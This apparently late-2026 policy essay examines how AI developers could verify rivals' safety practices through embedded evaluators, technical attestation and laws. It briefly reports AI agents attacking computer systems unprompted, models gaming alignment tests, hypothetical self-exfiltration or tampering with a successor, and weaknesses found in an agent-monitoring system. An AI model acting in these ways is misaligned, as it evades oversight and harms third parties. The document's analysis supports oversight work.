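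Anthropic's later conduct complicates the debate. Karnofsky had not expected any leading company to slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. It planned to try waiting two weeks before using its most advanced models to train their successors.

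Anthropic did not present any of these delays as a response to how careful its competitors were. Since April its policy had stated explicitly that it could pause whenever it thought fit. Supporters of the rewrite can therefore point out that the company slowed down without a promise forcing it to. But the delays also support the critics' view that everything depends on what Anthropic's leaders think at the time. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A rival willing to slow down if Anthropic did would have learned of the delay from his essay, and could not have known in advance how long it would last.

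## How can a developer know that its rivals are paying for safety?

When Anthropic delayed the training of its next model in November 2026, its rivals had only the company's word for it. Anyone with satellite pictures can count a data centre's buildings and estimate its power use, but the pictures don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model, answer customers' queries or test safeguards. If a developer will be careful only when its rivals are, it needs better evidence than satellite pictures and its rivals' word.

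### Four things to show

A developer would want to know that a rival's safeguard exists, runs on the model in use, works, and gets enough resources.

Publishing a tool goes a long way towards showing that a safeguard exists, since anyone can download it and try it.

Outsiders can partly check whether a safeguard is running by sending a public chatbot requests that a filter ought to block, as FAR.AI did in its search for jailbreaks. But companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders normally can't query them. Outsiders also can't reach all of a company's other traffic, so even a thorough test of the public chatbot would have missed the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractor chats. The model outsiders test may also differ from the one customers get. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in a popular public ranking, where it came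 second, and released a different version.

A published test helps show that a safeguard works, because everyone can apply the same measure. The evidence is much weaker when a developer tests its own models and chooses which results to report. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, it has about an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The developer could then truthfully report only a pass.

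A company can also present a real finding in a flattering way. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company added that the overall speed-up plausibly did exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low.

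Another problem is that developers can train their models towards a known test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), but training may only have taught the models to game those tests. Published tests are especially vulnerable because every developer has the questions. Keeping some questions secret helps, but then rivals have to trust whoever holds them.

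A company that hides nothing can still offer poor evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and people's tendency to answer such surveys inaccurately.

Outside reviewers with internal access have found faults that AI companies had missed. In March 2026 METR, an AI safety nonprofit, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, after three weeks of work with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. A rival without such access could not have found these faults with any published tool.

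Resources are the hardest of the four to show. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling superhuman AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team responsible had never received that share. In the meantime, outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

A published safety tool helps a little, since anyone who runs it learns roughly what a rival would have to spend to use it. But spending alone is a poor measure of how careful a developer is. Anthropic's filters became better and far cheaper to run, so a developer that spends less may be just as careful. More specific questions would be more useful, such as what share of its agents' actions a company monitors, or whether it really halted a training run for two weeks. The records needed to answer them are inside the company.

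### A lead that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* extends its main model so that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a fixed lag, *L*, until the firm deploys them. Profits and danger begin only at deployment. Both firms start by pacing at the speed of safety progress, *g*. Each keeps pacing as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and otherwise races permanently.

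The threat of a race deters cheating, but a rival can respond only after it discovers the cheating. A firm that secretly speeds up from *g* to 1 gains (1 − *g*) units of capability on its rival per unit of time, so it is (1 − *g*)*L* ahead when the rival finds out after time *L*. The rival can then race too, but neither firm can go faster than 1, so if the first firm keeps racing, it stays ahead until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

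The cost of secrecy is easy to work out for the profit and discount rates used earlier (*α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a discount rate of 3), with *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. Pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Racing in secret is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*) / 2.9.

The first term is what the firm earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns after the rival notices and starts to race.

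| Lag *L* | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Cheating doesn't pay if the lag is shorter than about 0.61. With a longer lag it does, so neither firm can count on the other to keep pacing. (The unit of time is arbitrary, so 0.61 does not stand for any particular number of months.)

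The longest lag that still allows pacing falls from 0.61 to about 0.20 if the hazard is 0.7 instead of 0.9, because the firms have less to fear from the race that follows discovery. A published safety tool that made models less dangerous, without speeding up later safety progress, could therefore leave pacing more vulnerable to secrecy. If the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is, and if the hazard is 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag. Racing by both firms also remains a stable outcome at every lag above zero, so a shorter lag can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

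Real secrecy may do more harm than this, because a developer can use a hidden model to help build the next one and so widen its lead faster. Hidden models can also be dangerous before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might run itself inside a company without permission, or tamper with its successor.

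Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside a developer, could shorten or remove the lag. METR's study of Anthropic supports this in one respect, since Anthropic's rivals learned the study's main estimate within a week of the end of the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training, headcount and the use of AI. They published the estimate on November 5.

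But the estimate was too imprecise to detect cheating. In the example above, a racing firm moves twice as fast as a pacing one. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, is so wide that a rival could easily mistake a pacing firm for a racing one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work within a company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to hosting them without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require other leading developers to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company kept to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key step towards making promises about pacing verifiable.

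One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving such access. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

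METR also gained more freedom to publish. Anthropic could veto an entire METR review under the earlier terms, although it removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Under the new arrangement, it has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require METR to leave out certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

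OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the insides of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe terms that are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

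| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Most of what Anthropic's own risk team can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and selected internal tests |
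| Publication | No veto over conclusions; some redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may ask for redactions |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee could hardly raise a worry in confidence. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

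Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair. For a rival, the most serious restriction is probably that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, since the hidden capabilities of such models make pacing hard to sustain. METR may fill part of the gap, because it plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

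Other developers have accepted some outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot on the danger of AI agents escaping control inside the companies that build them. Google and Meta took part alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, but xAI did not. Companies that signed the White House Accord have since pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which is a looser promise than giving them employee-like access.

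Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. American bank supervisors have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order it to change its conduct, and the bank can't send them away. METR has none of these powers, but it publishes its findings, while supervisors keep most of theirs confidential. Supervisors' powers don't help if they are used too late. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023.

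### Secrets, security and dependence

Developers object that the best evidence of their conduct is often the information their rivals most want. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. When Anthropic redacted the report on its pace of research, METR had the right to disclose that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which topics were left out, but they have to trust METR's judgment.

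Answers to narrower questions would reveal less. If a developer promised its rivals that it monitored all its internal agents, an evaluator could confirm or deny this without describing the monitor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around trying to verify or refute developers' safety claims. Cotra worries that talk of verifying is premature, because companies don't make claims that outsiders can cleanly check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

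That is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe. It is weaker against claims about how long a delay lasted or how much a monitor covers, which evaluators can check against company records. A rival that wants to know whether others are making sacrifices for safety mainly needs evidence for claims like these.

Security is another worry, because a thief could get in through anyone with access. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work on company premises with company equipment, which reduces the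 need to take secrets elsewhere.

Evaluators also depend on the firms they assess, because a developer currently chooses its own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, though it used the company's models for free, and donors had committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either. But evaluators need access to models to do their work, and they might soften a criticism to keep that access.

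METR's record is mildly reassuring on this point, because it criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and had much wider access by the autumn. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Rivals might trust evaluators more if several developers had chosen them together.

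### Checks by machine

Engineers have proposed technical checks that would reveal less to visitors and rely less on anyone's honesty. The closest to everyday use is attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of which program it has loaded. A developer could use this to show that requests to a model pass through a filter, and some of Nvidia's AI chips already support it. But in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could, with equipment costing less than $1,000, extract the secret keys that some widely used processors sign these statements with. A developer has that access to its own servers, and it can also leave servers out of the check.

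Checking a claim about training is harder. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described a method in which a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the data it used. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each and checks that the result roughly matches the saved copy. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has faked 5% of them. An inspector who repeats 60 has a 95% chance of catching at least one fake, and needs 0.6% of the computing power of the original run.

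Choi and colleagues tested their method on small language models. The method can show that a training run went as the developer described, but not that the developer did no other runs. To close that gap, Shavit proposed in a separate paper that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that governments track who owns large numbers of chips. Both steps would need chip makers' help, and the tracking would need many countries to take part.

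A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer show how it had trained a model without revealing the model or the data. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million parameters. Leading language models are thousands of times larger, and training them takes a very large number of steps.

People at the leading companies evidently did not think the tools were ready in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement from that July in which 1,386 of them urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn rely on people rather than such tools. People would still be needed even with a perfect record of computing use, because it would not show whether a training run had made a model safer or only more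 capable.

Verification tools can also be published. The method for checking training runs is public, and so is the standard that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside test should disclose, including which system the testers examined, what tools it could use and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. Publishing such methods helps an honest developer prove its claims and makes it harder for a reluctant one to argue that no good method exists. But only the rival can grant access to its training records, its internal models and the staff who could answer questions.

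## What have agreements and proposed laws added so far?

Rival developers have sometimes agreed to tell each other things they would not publish. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats such as attempted misuse, and dangerous new capabilities.

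Private sharing works better than publication when the information is dangerous. If a developer finds a jailbreak that works on its rivals' models, publishing it would teach it to attackers, but a confidential warning lets the rivals repair their filters first. The agreement is also a limited mutual commitment, since each member shares because it expects the others to. But it mainly addresses a knowledge-sharing problem. Members don't have to act on warnings, and outsiders can hardly tell how much they share. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, was not a member when the Forum announced the agreement.

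### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish them. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

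The common deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first policies in the first ten days of February 2025, which is about as close as the industry has come to adopting policies simultaneously. xAI published a draft that applied only to future models and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Four more companies had signed by then, making twenty, but METR counted only twelve published policies at the end of 2025.

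No court or inspector could rule on whether a company had kept the commitments. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments, and the dispute went no further.

The companies also chose their own thresholds, so a company in difficulty could keep its promise by changing the threshold. The promise not to develop a model made no exception for cases where rivals were careless. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company go ahead in some cases because of what its rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the plain wording it accepted in Seoul.

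### Four layers of control and no speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has fewer signatories, but they include most of the leading American developers. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). xAI's signature matters most, because the company had not joined the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

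Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
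4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Banks and other large companies use similar layers, which are a sensible way to stop a company from deceiving itself but do less to reassure its competitors. Gan points out that the companies don't have to publish the audit results. If an auditor told Meta's board that the company monitored only half of its internal agents, Google might never find out. The accord also has no penalties and leaves companies free to develop models as fast as they like.

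In Gan's race model, such audits can reduce the risk but cannot slow the race. If they led all three labs to double the share of computing power they spend on safety, from 5% to 10%, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 59%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 5%. Audits might instead make safety research more productive, but the labs would again lose part of the gain by speeding up, because in both cases arriving first is worth as much to each lab as before. Gan adds that turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each lab choose its own speed.

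The direction of this argument is convincing, although the figures come from Gan's high-risk scenario. Gan does not model how well the audits work, so the calculation leaves out the benefit of catching a dangerous model before it does damage. It also leaves out what rivals could do with the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could keep to a slower pace if they discovered each other's hidden progress quickly enough. Audits shared among the signatories might therefore slow the race a little after all, but the accord does not require sharing.

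### What the signatories have done since

By December Anthropic and OpenAI had both brought in outside evaluators, which fits the third layer. Both had announced this more than two weeks before the accord, so the accord was probably not the reason. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses its newest models to improve their successors. In his November essay, Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic's voluntary wait is roughly a fifth of the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too, which suggests how much a common rule might add to one company's goodwill.

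The other signatories have mostly offered statements. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Their account of that day does not mention Meta, xAI or Nvidia. VandeHei and Allen write that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

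### From an open letter to a bill

Employees, rather than companies, began the campaign for a slower pace. Their open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", called for better pacing tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or in all countries, may build AI above a specified capability level.

The letter committed no company to anything, and its signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. It did provide a little assurance, because a manager who believed that only their own staff were worried could now see that people at rival companies were worried too.

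In September Amodei set out a plan with three steps. A single company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second step requires developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. The third requires governments to reach whatever agreements are possible with authoritarian countries. Amodei does not think the steps have to come strictly in this order. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

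The second step needs governments too, partly because of competition law. American courts might treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and this uncertainty alone may deter cautious companies (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei listed possible agreements for the third step, from easiest to hardest. Countries might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting them to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and getting them to limit how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

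In November Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

| Principle | What developers or the government would have to do | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Evidence about models that rivals cannot see |
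| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models; the government may block a release, internal use or training | A common judgment of what is too dangerous |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives outsiders roughly employee-like access | Assurance that rivals keep the rules |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Developers wait before using a much stronger model to improve future ones | The same delay for everyone |
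| Pacing | The government moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | A common rule on speed |

The first three principles would mainly produce information that the government would need to enforce the last two. The hardest remaining task is to define "significantly greater capabilities" for the waiting period and an unacceptable risk for the power to block. Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its own research threshold, which shows how difficult such definitions are even for one company.

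OpenAI has also proposed legislation. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's framework was far more specific about preemption, which would stop American states from passing their own AI laws, than about thresholds, methods of measurement and who would do the assessments. A federal law like this could remove the states' rules before any federal rule worked. Amodei wants a federal law to mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with both points.

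### Why a law can do without trust

A law can supply commitment by changing what a developer gains from breaking its word. North and South faced a free-rider problem at a safety cost of 7. Suppose a government now imposes a fine *f* on any developer that goes without the safeguard.

If South is careful, North gets 1 by being careful and 2 − *f* by being fast, so it prefers to be careful once the fine exceeds 1. If South is fast, North gets −6 by being careful and −*f* by being fast, so the fine must exceed 6. Between those values the developers have an assurance problem, and North needs to believe that the chance of South being careful is above (6 − *f*)/5:

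| Fine | Confidence in South that North needs |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No amount is enough |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 20% |
| Above 6 | None |

A fine thus has the same effect on this choice as making the safeguard cheaper by the same amount. Once the fine exceeds 6, North uses the safeguard even if it is certain that South will not. The developers no longer have to trust each other, but they have to believe that the government will enforce the law. If the government catches only half of violations, the fine must exceed 12 to have the same effect. A government could also block the offending model, which would remove the advantage of being fast instead of charging for it.

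Existing penalties, such as the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53, are probably too small to work this way on the largest companies. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Bad publicity and customers' lawsuits may worry the company more than the fine.

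### Should the companies police themselves?

President Trump prefers to leave enforcement to the companies. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only "a start".

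Self-policing has advantages. The companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay, while Congress had passed nothing by December. A company can also correct a badly chosen threshold in an afternoon, and some of Anthropic's early thresholds needed correcting. But a voluntary promise holds only while each company wants to keep it, and xAI blocked some of Grok's images only where the law required it. Amodei objects that even if most developers were completely safe, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

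Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down need Washington's permission, and *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this question as calling their bluff. Companies don't need permission, as Anthropic's delay in November proved, and Altman said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law. But the question doesn't address the reason for a common rule, which is that a company may sincerely be willing to wait 90 days if its rivals do and only 14 if they don't.

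### Whom would common rules protect?

Sacks's most serious accusation is "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it and burden its competitors. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. The arithmetic supports him, since a compliance cost of $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and half the revenue of one earning $10 million.

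Amodei had already replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that a city shouldn't go without such rules just because large chains can comply more easily.

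Exempting small companies answers much of the objection about costs, but it weakens protection. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A law that exempts small companies does nothing about the least safe developer if that developer is small. An exemption based on what a model can do seems better than one based on revenue, since a small company with a dangerous model would still have to comply. But small companies would then have to pay for tests to find out whether their models are dangerous, unless the government paid.

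Whether a rule would protect its sponsor's lead depends partly on which developers it would hold back. A waiting period for much stronger models would bind the developer with the strongest model first, and its competitors could catch up in the meantime, so protecting its lead would be a strange reason for Anthropic to propose one. A limit on the pace of the whole industry is more suspicious, because it could keep developers in their current rankings for years. Neither point establishes Amodei's motives, but a rule can be good for the public even if its sponsor profits from it.

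Sacks also objects that AI is too powerful to centralise. A government that can block any model has great power over the companies and their customers, and could use it to reward its friends. Amodei would require a defined administrative procedure so that officials could not decide arbitrarily or in secret. How well that would work depends on the courts and on who holds office. According to Kahn, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, so the government can interfere with a model even without the law Amodei wants.

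It is unclear whether any such law will be enacted. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might be willing to cooperate.

### Where the law stops

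An American law cannot fine a company in China that has no business in the United States. If the law makes North use the safeguard but cannot reach South because South is abroad, North gets −6 and South gets 2, which is worse for North than having no law. Sacks made this argument in July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American models on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He also fears that American models would have to wait for approval while Chinese models would not.

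Amodei accepts that domestic rules must not hand the lead to China. He would combine them with stricter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, an end to Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and better protection of model weights. These measures would slow foreign developers without their consent, so that American developers could be more careful without falling behind. Kahn points out that China already has some stricter AI laws than the United States, but the ones he mentions cover the labelling of data and of AI-generated content, and would hardly slow research.

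The objection is stronger if the American lead is small. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept up their pace, two waiting periods of 90 days would use up the lead, whereas a two-year lead would be long enough for several. Kimi K3's results suggest that the lead is small in some areas, though good scores on a few benchmarks don't show that a developer has caught up in every area. The objection also applies much less to cheap safeguards. Adding a filter that raised computing costs by 1% would not eliminate the American lead, whatever China did.

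A domestic law would end the race among American developers, and AI Futures Project suggests it may be good to start with one before seeking an international agreement. But even the strictest domestic law would not fully address dangers that cross borders, such as a downloaded model helping someone make a biological weapon.

### A hotline, and what to say on it

The United States and China have taken one small step together, toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House made moves to establish it around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, and Amodei welcomed them in his November essay. The model for such arrangements is the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

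A hotline could be valuable if a swarm of AI agents escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other. A quick explanation might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, which would benefit both sides even if they trust each other very little. But a hotline only works if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline also doesn't limit what either country builds.

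Companies have a similar gap in their planning. Mengesha argues that their safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and do little to prepare anyone to respond together when prevention fails. Even if safeguards had a 99% chance of stopping each dangerous failure, the chance that at least one got through in a year with 200 independent failures would be about 87%.

The policies have triggers for action, but each company's triggers apply only inside that company and usually to one kind of danger at a time. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures. In another of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's systems but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how serious the escape is. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would all have to act in such cases, and might be discussing who does what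 for the first time.

Other fields have prepared for emergencies in different ways. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. In the United States, a designated agency for each critical industry brings companies together before a crisis. Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans for AI. A public authority would choose the scenarios, and each plan would include the triggers for action and the resources set aside for it. Reviewers could discover, for instance, that three developers all expected the same cloud provider to shut down a runaway model, and that the provider had no plan to do so.

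Companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, as Mengesha concedes, and might lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list. Regular exercises would expose some of this. One country or a few companies could start the registry, because it would need only a set of scenarios, a reviewing body and some willing participants. Mengesha considers worldwide agreement on uniform standards unrealistic while countries distrust each other, and would accept procedures compatible enough to connect later instead.

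The table compares these instruments on the four coordination goods. The last two rows cover proposals and show what they would supply if governments adopted them.

| Instrument | Mutual commitment | Simultaneous adoption | Shared threshold | Assurance about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | To share information | No | No | A little, among members |
| Seoul commitments | Yes, without enforcement | Partly, through a common deadline for policies | No, each company sets its own | Published policies only |
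| White House Accord | Yes, without penalties | No common date | Not yet, though the regular meetings might produce one | Little, unless companies share their audits |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No | No | No | Some evidence of what rivals' staff believe |
| US-China incident hotline | At most to keep a channel open | No | No | Only about incidents that the other side reports |
| Registry of emergency plans | Yes, if participants post bonds | No | No, but a shared set of scenarios | About plans, not present conduct |
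| Law based on the five principles | Yes, within the United States | Yes, from the day it takes effect | Yes, if regulators can define one | Yes, through tests and evaluators |
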